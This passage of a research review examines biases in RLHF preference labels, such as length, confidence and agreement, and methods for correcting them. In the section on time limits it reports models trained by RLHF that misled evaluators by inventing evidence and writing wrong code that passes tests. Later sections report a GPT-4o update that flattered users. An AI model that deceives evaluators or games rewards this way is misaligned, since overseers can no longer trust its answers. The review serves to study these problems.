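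The HH-RLHF feature covers both admitting uncertainty and dodging the question. A rater who rejects such answers may want a direct answer where one is possible and have no objection to honest doubt. Movva and colleagues point out that a model trained on these labels could still learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether.

The distinction is visible in PRISM because its prompts concern subjects such as abortion and religion. Its raters marked answers down by 8 points for asserting definitive opinions and by 14 for declining to express any. They seem to have wanted the model to discuss the question without taking a side. Consistent with this, *Inverse Constitutional AI* found that a rule favouring "a definitive stance without nuance" reproduced 49.1% of the PRISM labels to which it applied. The same rule reproduced 57.1% on Arena, though it applied to only about one pair in nine there.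 Yet Findeis and colleagues found that PRISM raters resembled Arena users in favouring confident answers. These findings can all hold if raters like a confident manner but dislike partisanship.

On Reddit, definitive and unqualified answers gained 8 points. Readers there were often reading personal advice from other people, so the result may not apply to a chatbot's factual answers.

### Agreement with the user

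The best-known evidence on agreement comes from Sharma and colleagues (2023), who examined which features of answers predicted human preference labels. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, one of the most predictive features was whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. The preference model (another name for a reward model) scored sycophantic responses above truthful ones.

The first finding does not by itself explain the second. Users are often right, so raters who care only about accuracy would still choose answers that agree with the user more often. Evidence of sycophancy has to come from how raters choose when the user is wrong. A feature's rank among predictors also doesn't measure the size of its effect, so it can't be compared with a reward gap.

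More recent work measures qualities related to agreement. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Cheng and colleagues, which found that the preferred answers in several preference data sets were more validating and more indirect. In Community Alignment, answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism gained 12 points. Reddit voters instead favoured answers that took a critical stance and stressed harmful consequences, which Movva and colleagues regard as the opposite of sycophancy. None of these features is the same as agreeing with a user's stated belief, since an optimistic answer can correct a pessimistic user and a gloomy one can flatter them.

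### How large the associations are

Most of the shares in the table lie between 43% and 60%. Always picking the longer answer matches about 57% of Arena's labels, so length alone doesn't explain most of the voters' choices. The associations with length in MultiPref and with bullet points in Community Alignment are clearly stronger.

Some of the modest values may be too low, because when a language model decides which answer has more of a trait, its random mistakes pull the measured association towards zero. This can also distort comparisons between traits. On Arena, greater factual correctness has a strength of 0.11 and verbosity has 0.16, but a language model can judge length much more reliably than truth, so these figures do not show that voters care more about length than about accuracy.

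A regression on all of Movva and colleagues' features predicts choices only moderately well. Given one pair in which the first answer won and one in which it lost, it gives the first answer that won a higher predicted chance of winning 67% of the time, compared with 77% for a reward model trained on the same data and 50% for guessing.

Raters in different data sets also have opposite preferences about some features. Flippant jokes raise an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena but lower it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters like an informal tone, while PRISM raters dislike it more than any other feature that Movva and colleagues compared across data sets. Arena voters penalise refusals by 31 points, often choosing an unsafe answer over a proper refusal, whereas HH-RLHF raters prefer refusals of violent or illegal requests. In these cases, volunteers and website voters have the opposite preference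 to paid raters, but pay may not be the reason, because the prompts, instructions and candidate answers also differed.

A strong association can still be a poor guide to what raters want. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. The raters were probably rejecting a digression, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise sustainability even when the user asks about it.

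## When the longer answer is also the better one

Raters who care nothing about length can still produce labels that favour longer answers. Suppose raters want the more complete of two answers and pick it 90% of the time. In 60% of the pairs they see, the longer answer is also the more complete one. In the other 40%, the shorter answer is more complete, so raters choose the longer one only 10% of the time. Overall, the longer answer wins

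$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58,$$

or 58% of comparisons. This is close to the share that longer answers won in the Arena and PRISM labels. Yet the label tilt for length is zero here, because raters choose the more complete answer equally often whether it is long or short. The association comes entirely from confounding between length and completeness.

The 58% figure depends on the pairs as well as the raters. The same raters would choose the longer answer 50% of the time if it were more complete in half the pairs, and 74% of the time if it were more complete in 80% of them. Confounding can also hide a real preference for length. If these raters also had a tilt of 0.405 towards length, but the shorter answer were more complete in 60% of the pairs, the longer answer would win only 46% of comparisons.

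### How sampling links length to quality

Length and quality are easily linked when the two answers come from different sources. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts to train an early OpenAI reward model. Their published counts imply that about 41% of the pairs contained two summaries from the same source. Another 44% set a summary written by a person against one from a model, and the rest paired different models or sampling methods. If one source writes summaries that are both longer and better, length will predict the labels even when raters ignore it. The models the team trained on human feedback fit this description. They wrote longer summaries than the human references and did especially well on coverage, which is how much of a post's important information a summary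 includes.

Pairs from a single model can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Stiennon and colleagues also had raters compare summaries that one model had written with the same sampling settings. The longer summary won 54% to 57% of these comparisons for three models summarising Reddit posts, and 62% for a model summarising news articles. Differences in ability between models can't explain those figures, but one summary may still include an important point that the other leaves out.

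Whether a longer answer is better also depends on the prompt. A request for a thorough explanation favours longer answers, while a yes-or-no question may favour shorter ones. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt asking whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 chose the longer of two answers, while people chose the shorter.

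Length limits can make length correlate with quality, either positively or negatively. If both answers have the same limit, one that reaches it will be at least as long as the other and may lack a conclusion, so the longer answer is sometimes worse. If one model has a lower limit than the other, its truncated answers will be shorter and less complete. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes cutting over-long summaries before raters saw them, though few summaries reached the limit.

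### What gets lost at equal length

An answer usually has to be longer to say more, so comparing answers at equal length removes part of what made some of them better.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, raters judged how well each summary used its own token budget, such as 100 or 200 tokens. With this criterion, length had no significant effect on their ratings. But they were rating efficiency, which is different from which summary a reader would prefer.

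Subtracting the apparent effect of length can introduce a bias against length that no rater had. In the opening example, a developer who saw only the 58% might deduct its log-odds, 0.32, from the longer answer's score in every pair. The predicted win rate of a more complete answer would then be 93% if it was the shorter one and 87% if it was the longer one.

In Stiennon and colleagues' tests on news articles, raters gave the first three sentences of an article an average quality score of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the reference summary, which came from the news site's own highlights. The three sentences were about 50% longer than the reference. A regression predicted that they would score 5.68 at the same length, so by this estimate length accounts for about 80% of the difference.

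The researchers then read the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference. In 13 of them, the reference omitted a key point of the article, and in 10 it contained information that the article did not. Leaving out a key point makes a summary both shorter and worse, so the length effect in the regression can include the effect of the omission.

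### Adjusting for length with a regression

For their main results, Stiennon and colleagues used a regression to estimate how two models would compare at equal length. It predicts each choice from the sources of the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ chosen})}{P(B \text{ chosen})} = \alpha_A - \alpha_B + \lambda \log \frac{L_A}{L_B}.$$

Here α is the strength of a source, L is the length of a summary and λ is the weight of length. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and leaves the length-controlled preference. The adjustment reduced raters' preference for the human-feedback models over the references by about 5%, but raters would still have preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over a model of the same size trained only on example summaries.

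λ can still include the value of the extra information in a source's longer answers, as can happen with LMSYS's style control for Arena votes, which has the same form. The method also assumes that a given increase in length is worth the same in every answer. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used it to compare models whose summaries averaged between 132 and 164 characters, and calls it imperfect because the regression may not have learned the relation between length and preference accurately. In Stiennon and colleagues' news results, the gain that went with an extra 100 characters ranged from 0.14 to 1.28 points across all sources. It was 0.63 points for the smaller of two pretrained models and 0.30 for the larger, although their summaries averaged 141 and 142 characters.

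A regression is also unreliable when the sources' lengths hardly overlap. The models trained on Reddit posts wrote news summaries about half as long as those by models trained on news. With so few summaries of similar length, any estimate at equal length depends heavily on the regression formula.

### Measuring the information in an answer

Hu and colleagues try to measure what the extra words contribute. They divide an answer's quality into *desirability*, which includes correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and *information mass*. They measure information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt, so repeating a passage adds nothing. They assume that quality is the sum of the two and that only information mass depends on length.

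One test of the idea used 805 instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, with GPT-4 both writing and judging the answers. Answers pasted three times, which tripled their length without adding information, won fewer than half of their comparisons with normal answers. Answers padded with unrelated details had about the same entropy as normal ones and also lost. Asking for more detail raised both entropy and the win rate, while asking for brevity lowered both. Length alone evidently isn't enough to make GPT-4 prefer an answer. But an answer pasted three times has an obvious defect, so its losses don't rule out a slight preference for length among ordinary answers.

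People also judged some of these answers, first against GPT-4's standard answers and then against answers that GPT-4 wrote to fall in the same 200-word length band.

| What the prompt asked for | Human win rate against standard answers | Human win rate against answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detail | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Detail, relevance and logic | 66.7% | 58.9% |

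In each row, matching the lengths brought the win rate about halfway back to 50%. The part that disappeared could reflect a preference for length or for the information that came with it. Some effect of length may also remain, since answers of 50 and 190 words fall in the same band.

Hu and colleagues criticise AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate and remove the contribution of length. It gave the answers in the last row 49%, while people gave them 67%. However, the first figure is an estimate for answers of equal length, and the second comes from human verdicts on answers of unequal length. When the human verdicts are limited to answers of similar length, the gap falls from 17 points to about 10, and for the brief answers it falls from 24 points to 6.

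Entropy is also an imperfect measure of useful information, because an irrelevant or invented detail can be as unpredictable as a helpful one. Desirability may depend on length after all, since a longer answer contains more claims that could be wrong.

### Editing one answer into two

Researchers can also create pairs in which length and content don't vary together. A counterfactual pair is two versions of one answer, edited so that, as nearly as possible, only one cue differs. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) change length but not content by adding or removing filler, repeating or pruning sentences, and paraphrasing. They change content but not length by removing, expanding or replacing details. They sort answers into five length bands, treat answers in the same band as equally long, and use a classifier to check that the length edits have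 preserved the meaning.

Making a text longer changes either its total information or its information per sentence. A rater who rejects a version that only adds words may still want more detail, so anyone measuring how much the labels favor length has to specify which of the two stays constant.

Real edits often change several things at once. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a 10-word sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a 41-word one. The longer version adds particular exercises, a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol. It is also more hedged and harder to read. A person or a reward model could prefer either version for reasons other than length, which makes the human judgments the researchers collected on such pairs harder to interpret.

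### Rewriting an answer twice

Language models also make changes that nobody requested, such as tidying formatting, correcting punctuation and adopting a more formal tone, and these may affect a reward model's score. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by having GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice.

If the original is short, GPT-4o first makes it longer and then makes the longer version short again. If the original is long, GPT-4o shortens it and then lengthens it. RATE leaves the original's score out of the calculation and compares the two rewrites:

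$$\text{estimate} = R(\text{longer rewrite}) - R(\text{shorter rewrite}),$$

where R is the reward model's score. Both versions now have GPT-4o's polish, so its effect on the score should cancel on average. The average over all answers estimates the causal effect of length on the score.

Reber and colleagues publish scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model, for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit. The table multiplies the scores by 1,000. The single-rewrite column compares the original with the first rewrite, again subtracting the shorter version's score from the longer one's.

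| Answer about | Original length | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooter games | Short | 116.7 | 154.6 | 147.4 | +37.9 | +7.3 |
| Solid-state drives | Short | 133.9 | 173.5 | 163.3 | +39.7 | +10.3 |
| Aluminium foil | Short | 78.6 | 95.4 | 104.1 | +16.8 | −8.7 |
| Industrialisation | Short | 106.4 | 128.3 | 120.8 | +21.9 | +7.5 |
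| Baseball and cricket | Long | 140.2 | 132.6 | 125.1 | +7.6 | −7.5 |
| Gravity | Long | 79.4 | 77.7 | 83.1 | +1.7 | +5.4 |
| The website Digg | Long | 137.1 | 113.3 | 109.9 | +23.8 | −3.4 |
| Hurricanes | Long | 135.2 | 134.3 | 139.7 | +0.9 | +5.4 |

The naive method compares the average scores of the long and short originals and gives a length effect of 14.1. The single-rewrite estimate averages 18.8, and the RATE estimate 2.0. The last two differ because the single-rewrite method counts improvements from the rewriting itself as an effect of length. The short originals' average score rose from 108.9 to 133.9 after GPT-4o had lengthened them and shortened them again. Eight answers are far too few to measure ArmoRM's bias, but they show how much the estimate can depend on the method.

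On the full data, Reber and colleagues found that the naive method overstated the length bias of another public reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. Its developers had designed a related model to reduce that bias. Under RATE, the related model showed no length bias but penalised complex answers, while ArmoRM had neither problem.

The team also tested RATE on a classifier that scores film reviews by how positive they are, assuming that length has almost no effect on its scores. They selected reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to zero. As this link between length and positivity strengthened, the naive estimate of length's effect grew, but the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

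The cancellation depends on two assumptions. First, the effect of unintended changes on the score must not depend on the answer's length or content. Second, GPT-4o must make the same kinds of unintended changes whether it is lengthening or shortening. The second assumption is doubtful for length. If GPT-4o adds facts when it lengthens and drops them when it shortens, RATE will count the value of those facts as an effect of length. GPT-4o also didn't have the prompt, so it had no direct way to check whether a detail it added was relevant. Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction determines which attribute they are measuring. For length, that is the effect of asking GPT-4o for a longer version, including any other changes it makes.

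Researchers have to remove confounding from both the reward model's scores and the raters' labels before comparing them. Suppose a reward model matches the raters in the opening example exactly. It scores the more complete answer 2.20 higher, the log-odds of a 90% preference, and gives nothing for length. Comparing its true reward gap for length, zero, with the label association of 0.32 would suggest that training had weakened a preference. The longer answers' raw scores are 0.44 higher on average, because they are more often the complete ones. Comparing that difference with the true label tilt of zero would suggest that training had introduced a bias. Comparing the raw figures, 0.44 and 0.32, would suggest that training had amplified one.

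## How working conditions shape raters' choices

Regressions and counterfactual pairs can estimate how strongly raters favor longer answers, but they can't explain why. A rater who picks the longer answer as a shortcut, and not because they want the extra length, might choose differently with more time.

The claim that shortcuts explain the labels' bias has four parts, and each needs its own evidence.

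| Premise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Checking an answer's content is costly | Raters often misjudge answers that experts can verify, and do better with more time or knowledge |
| Surface cues are cheap to notice | Haste or ignorance weakens the effect of accuracy on raters' choices more than the effect of length or tone |
| Pay and deadlines reward speed | Raters check less when they earn more by finishing sooner |
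| Hurried labels lean further towards cues than considered ones | The same people label the same pairs in both conditions, and the label tilt is larger when they hurry |

The last premise doesn't follow from the others. Suppose a rater has no length preference between two equally good answers when she checks them, but picks the longer one 70% of the time when she doesn't. If she checks 80% of her pairs, the longer answer wins 54% of the time, a label tilt of 0.16. If a deadline cuts her checking to 30% of pairs, the longer answer wins 64% of the time and the tilt rises to 0.58. But a rater who values detail and clicks almost at random when rushed would show a smaller tilt under pressure.

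### Errors under a time limit

People make many mistakes on difficult tasks when they have little time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge whether a model's answers were correct. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per question, although reading the whole passage at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases.

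The researchers had people judge the models' output before and after reinforcement learning. For the passages, they trained the models against two different reward models. For the programs, they rewarded the models for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
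|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on judgments made without a time limit | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Even before reinforcement learning, evaluators misjudged more than 40% of the answers about passages. The reference verdicts came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so the error rate indicates how far hurried judgments can depart from considered ones, but only roughly, because different people made the two kinds of judgment and the hurried evaluators were also given a model's argument for its answer.

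Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. The evaluators used their full three minutes on the passages, and they spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before (558 seconds against 540). Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on a passage question and $1.50 for a wrong one. Because this pay rewarded accuracy, the experiment supports the premise that checking takes time and effort but provides little evidence about the effects of pay that rewards speed.

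The study also shows which shortcuts evaluators take. Programmers first looked for lines likely to fail in unusual cases, then wrote a few tests. After training, the model's incorrect programs had fewer obvious errors, were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When answering questions about the passages, the trained model invented evidence or quoted it selectively. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because it cited statistics the model had made up.

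The time limits never changed, so the results can't show how many errors longer limits would have prevented. The evaluators were also judging correctness rather than choosing the answer they preferred. The reward model in the first row of the table learned from people who were told to do their best without a time limit, yet training against it raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 24 points, as much as training against Arena votes did. This counts against blaming hasty labels, since labels made without a time limit can evidently also leave weaknesses that a policy learns to exploit. When the model was instead rewarded for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

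### Crowd workers and experts

If cues such as length are easy to see and accuracy takes effort to check, raters who check less should give accuracy less weight relative to length. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying the length (about 50 or 100 words), the factual errors and the quality of the English. They edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had failed to make the requested errors. Then 377 crowd workers compared all the answers in pairs, and 20 experts compared a sample of 200 pairs.

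The results are Elo ratings, which come from chess and work like Bradley-Terry scores. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. The comparison below averages the gaps between matching kinds of answer.

| Difference between answers | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 words rather than 50, same kind of content | 93 points (63% wins) | 154 points (71% wins) |
| Correct rather than several major errors, same length | 50 points (57% wins) | 234 points (79% wins) |

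Doubling an answer's length mattered nearly twice as much to crowd workers as avoiding several major errors. To experts, it mattered about two-thirds as much as avoiding those errors. The ratings imply that crowd workers would choose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one 58% of the time, and experts would do so 31% of the time.

The effect of accuracy was about 80% smaller among crowd workers than among experts, while the effect of length was only 40% smaller. This supports the premise that length is easy to notice, but not the claim that less careful raters have a stronger preference for length, because length had a larger effect among the experts. A rater who often clicks carelessly will show weaker preferences of every kind.

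However, when Wu and Aji counted individual decisions instead of computing ratings, they found experts the least biased towards longer answers. In MultiPref, too, non-experts favoured verbose answers slightly more than experts did. Wu and Aji's expert ratings are also uncertain, because some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of the experts' comparisons.

The study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of time. The experts took about two minutes per comparison, while the crowd workers only had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but weren't specialists in the subjects, and the researchers had chosen questions that the general public could judge. The experts may also have preferred longer answers partly because the criteria they were told to use included the level of detail.

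Asking raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately had limited benefit in Wu and Aji's study. When crowd workers judged accuracy alone, they rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with several major errors 955. Experts distinguished the two much better. But when judging helpfulness, experts rated long correct answers 229 points above short ones, while crowd workers rated them 62 points above. Experts who catch factual errors may therefore still find longer answers more useful.

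### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

The form of the question also affects the labels. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) paid 26 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $18 an hour. Half scored single answers from 1 to 7, and the other half chose between two answers or called them equal. The researchers then turned the scores for 500 pairs into rankings and compared those rankings with the direct choices.

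The two methods agreed on 40.6% of pairs. Chance would produce about 33% agreement, given how often each method favoured either answer or resulted in a tie. Ties account for much of the mismatch, but even when both methods produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, since different workers did the two jobs. Among the workers who made direct choices, one worker's choice matched the verdict of the other three only 63% of the time, counting a tie on just one side as half a match.

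The format in which people judged answers also changed which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its direct choices between answers, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people chose between answers, the model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores improved it by 5.3. When people scored the answers, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on scores.

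It is less clear whether scoring answers or choosing between them encourages shortcuts, because Bansal and colleagues describe opposite patterns. In their summary, workers gave dense answers higher scores but favoured accuracy when choosing. In their worked example, the workers who chose between answers preferred the dense one, while those who scored it marked it down.

Neither format produced a preference for length. Chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, so crowd workers' labels don't always favour longer answers. These answers all came from one small model and could not exceed 128 tokens, which made them quick to read. Bansal and colleagues caution against concluding that people never prefer longer answers.

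### What a fast choice means

None of these three experiments isolates the effect of time pressure on preference labelling. A direct test would randomly give raters a short or a generous time limit, have them label the same counterfactual pairs, and compare how the two groups' labels tilt. Research on other tasks does not support a firm prediction. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025), a study of mental arithmetic with time-pressure feedback, cites work in which pressure sharpened people's focus and work in which it made them anxious or more prone to error.

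Response times could help, but a quick choice isn't necessarily a careless one. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. A strong preference reaches its threshold sooner, so fast choices tend to reflect strong preferences. In the simplest version of the model,

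$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ chosen})}{P(B \text{ chosen})} = 2av,$$

where v is the average speed at which evidence builds up for A, and a is the distance from the starting point to either threshold, in units that set the noise to one.

A rater in a hurry decides on less evidence, which means a lower decision threshold. Halving the threshold halves the log-odds of each preference, so a preference of 73% falls to 62%. Preferences for length and for accuracy weaken in the same proportion, so the labels become noisier and move towards 50%, but length gains no influence relative to accuracy. It gains influence only if the rater notices length before she has taken in the content. The labels' tilt towards longer answers grows only if taking in the content also corrects a first impression that favoured the longer answer.

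Researchers can't check either condition with most existing data. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), standard preference data sets for language models do not yet include response times, although recording them would take little extra work.

### Why a vote may not remove a shortcut

Majority voting works well when raters make mistakes independently. Suppose raters compare a short correct answer with a long incorrect one, and each has a 70% chance of picking the correct one, independently of the others. A majority vote among three raters is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote among 25 is right 98% of the time.

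If most raters judge by length, so that each has only a 45% chance of picking the correct answer, a majority vote of three raters is right 43% of the time and a majority vote of 25 is right only 31% of the time. This can happen even if the raters never talk to one another, as long as they use the same rule.

A majority vote can still be correct when raters share a shortcut. If the shortcut reduced each rater's accuracy only from 70% to 60%, a large panel would still nearly always choose the correct answer. The shortcut matters most when few raters can spot the error, or when two answers are equally good and nothing in their content offsets raters' preference for the longer one. If the developer trains on individual labels instead of majority votes, the shortcut shifts the labels by the same amount on average, however many are collected.

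Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this reasoning to raters under strain. If a fraction f of labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises their probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall probability rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50% probability becomes 53%, and an ideal reward model gives that kind of answer an extra 0.12 points of reward. The increase doesn't shrink as the data set grows.

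Strain that affects whole teams makes the shift harder to detect. For groups of n raters whose labels have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of independent raters is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The shift is still three percentage points, but the standard error of the estimate grows from 1.6 points to 7.2. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem, because people under the same strain would tend to agree. All these values are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters.

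Their specific hypothesis, which remains untested, is that sustained distress makes raters favour answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have faced violent material, high quotas and insecure contracts. If the hypothesis is right, the preference should grow as raters see more distressing material, and models trained on their ratings should show it on prompts about crisis or loneliness but not on neutral factual questions. Testing whether the preference grows with exposure would require records of individual raters, which developers don't publish.

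### When users rate answers to their own prompts

The baker who thinks her yeast is dead may pick the answer that agrees with her because she believes it. More time wouldn't help her unless she used it to learn about yeast. A rater who didn't share her belief would have less reason to pick that answer.

Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that labels favour agreement more strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also compares the answers, and that models trained on such labels become more sycophantic. They haven't tested this conjecture. Whether it holds depends on how much of the preference for agreement comes from raters defending their own beliefs. Raters may also favour agreement because it seems supportive, even when they know the user is wrong, and having someone else label the answers wouldn't remove that motive. Having both prompt writers and strangers compare the same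 answers would show how much the labels depend on who the rater is.

In 2025, feedback from people rating their own conversations may have affected a deployed model. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards it.

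Pay and deadlines can't explain the feedback ChatGPT users give, because they have no quota and earn nothing for clicking. But a click records an immediate reaction, and users can click without checking the answer. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Before release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive reactions. The difference between the users' and testers' reactions is consistent with a gap between immediate and considered judgments, although it doesn't show the same people changing their minds.

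OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and the company thought each change might have contributed. OpenAI published no results from a version trained without the thumbs signal, so the size of that signal's effect is unknown.

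## Whether preferring long and confident answers is a mistake

To know whether to correct for raters choosing longer or more confident answers, a developer has to decide what the labels represent and whether the raters would stand by them.

### Four things a label could express

A label could express the rater's *immediate liking*, which is how an answer strikes her as she reads it. It could express her *reflective preference*, the choice she would still make after reading both answers properly and learning the relevant facts. It could also express a *judgment about quality*, such as a belief that one answer is more accurate, and that belief can be false. Developers also use labels as evidence of *what serves the user*, which depends on what happens after the user reads the answer.

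Length and confidence don't always make an answer better, as two versions of the baker's problem show. In one, she gets the right advice, to let the dough rise for longer, along with paragraphs on flour and oven temperature that she never uses. In the other, she gets a confident answer that her yeast is dead and she must buy more, although the yeast is fine.

| What the label could express | Long answer with unused detail | Confident answer that is wrong |
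|---|---|---|
| Immediate liking | She likes how thorough it looks | She likes getting a clear instruction |
| Reflective preference | She may be glad of the extra detail or wish she had been spared it | She drops the answer once she learns that the yeast is alive |
| Judgment about quality | "More complete" is true | "Probably right" is false |
| What serves the user | She loses a minute of reading | She throws away good yeast and bakes another dense loaf |

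The baker can like the long answer without being wrong about anything. Her liking for the confident answer depends on a false belief.

The wording of the task affects what raters express. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowd workers to imagine they had sent the prompt and score how happy they would be with each answer. They asked another group to look for specific errors, using Google or Wikipedia to check facts. Raters can do the first task by reporting whether they immediately like an answer, but the second requires them to judge its quality.

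### Genuine preference or error

Paid raters, website volunteers and experts have all favoured longer answers in at least some data sets. Random errors would not produce the same preference in each group, which is one argument for taking raters' preferences at face value. Detail can also be useful when readers don't yet know which part they will need, and a clear statement is easier to act on than a hedged one. A developer who discounts these choices replaces the users' preferences with his own.

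But a recurring choice can still be a mistake. The two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal no matter how often someone looks at them. A developer who follows the labels also makes a decision for users, by giving their first reactions more weight than what they would say after trying the advice.

The argument that preferring long and confident answers is a mistake relies on cases where the choice changes. If raters abandon an answer when someone checks its facts, or if experts prefer the other answer and it later turns out to be better, the original label did not reflect what the rater wanted.

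Defenders of these preferences can reply that a choice may be reasonable even if new information would reverse it. Someone who can't check an answer has to rely on clues, and confidence is sometimes a good one. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, cite studies in which confident people were more often right, although the link was often weak and sometimes absent. Experts are also imperfect stand-ins for users, because they can establish whether the yeast is dead but not how much a beginner would like to read about flour.

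Developers often assume that preferring longer answers is a mistake. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute length bias partly to human raters who "disproportionately favor longer outputs", and treat the link between length and reward as spurious. The chosen answer was longer in 58% of pairs in their HH-RLHF test data, but raters who only wanted complete answers could also produce that share.

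### Why more labels cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, or policy:

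$$\pi = p(R).$$

Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants is compatible with every reward function.

Suppose a rater picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. At least three accounts of her fit perfectly:

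- She values length by 0.405 points and chooses with the random noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.
- She doesn't care about length. In a fifth of pairs she picks the longer answer out of habit, and in the rest she picks at random, which gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.
- She dislikes length by 0.405 points, and her planner systematically favours the answer she values less.

The third account is absurd, but no number of further labels would count against it, because all three predict the same labels.

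When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A person who wants nothing and just carries out her behaviour takes hardly any more code to describe than the behaviour itself. Reversing the signs of both the wants and the planner adds only a few symbols, so a person who wants the opposite and always fails is about as simple as a person who wants what she chooses. A realistic description of a person with human biases takes more code than any of these three. This part of the argument is less formal than the theorem, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could devise a language in which the realistic description is the shortest.

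A system that acts on the wrong account could cause severe consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, without assumptions about the planner, for any course of action there is a possible reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum.

Fitting a reward model already involves an assumption of this kind. The Bradley-Terry model treats departures from what a person wants as random noise, so it counts any systematic lean towards long or confident answers as part of what she wants. This does little harm if the aim is to predict her choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about imitation, where the inferred preferences need not match anyone's true intentions as long as they help to copy the behaviour. But developers use reward models to select answers that people have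 never compared, and then it matters whether the score reflects what people want or a mistake in their judgement.

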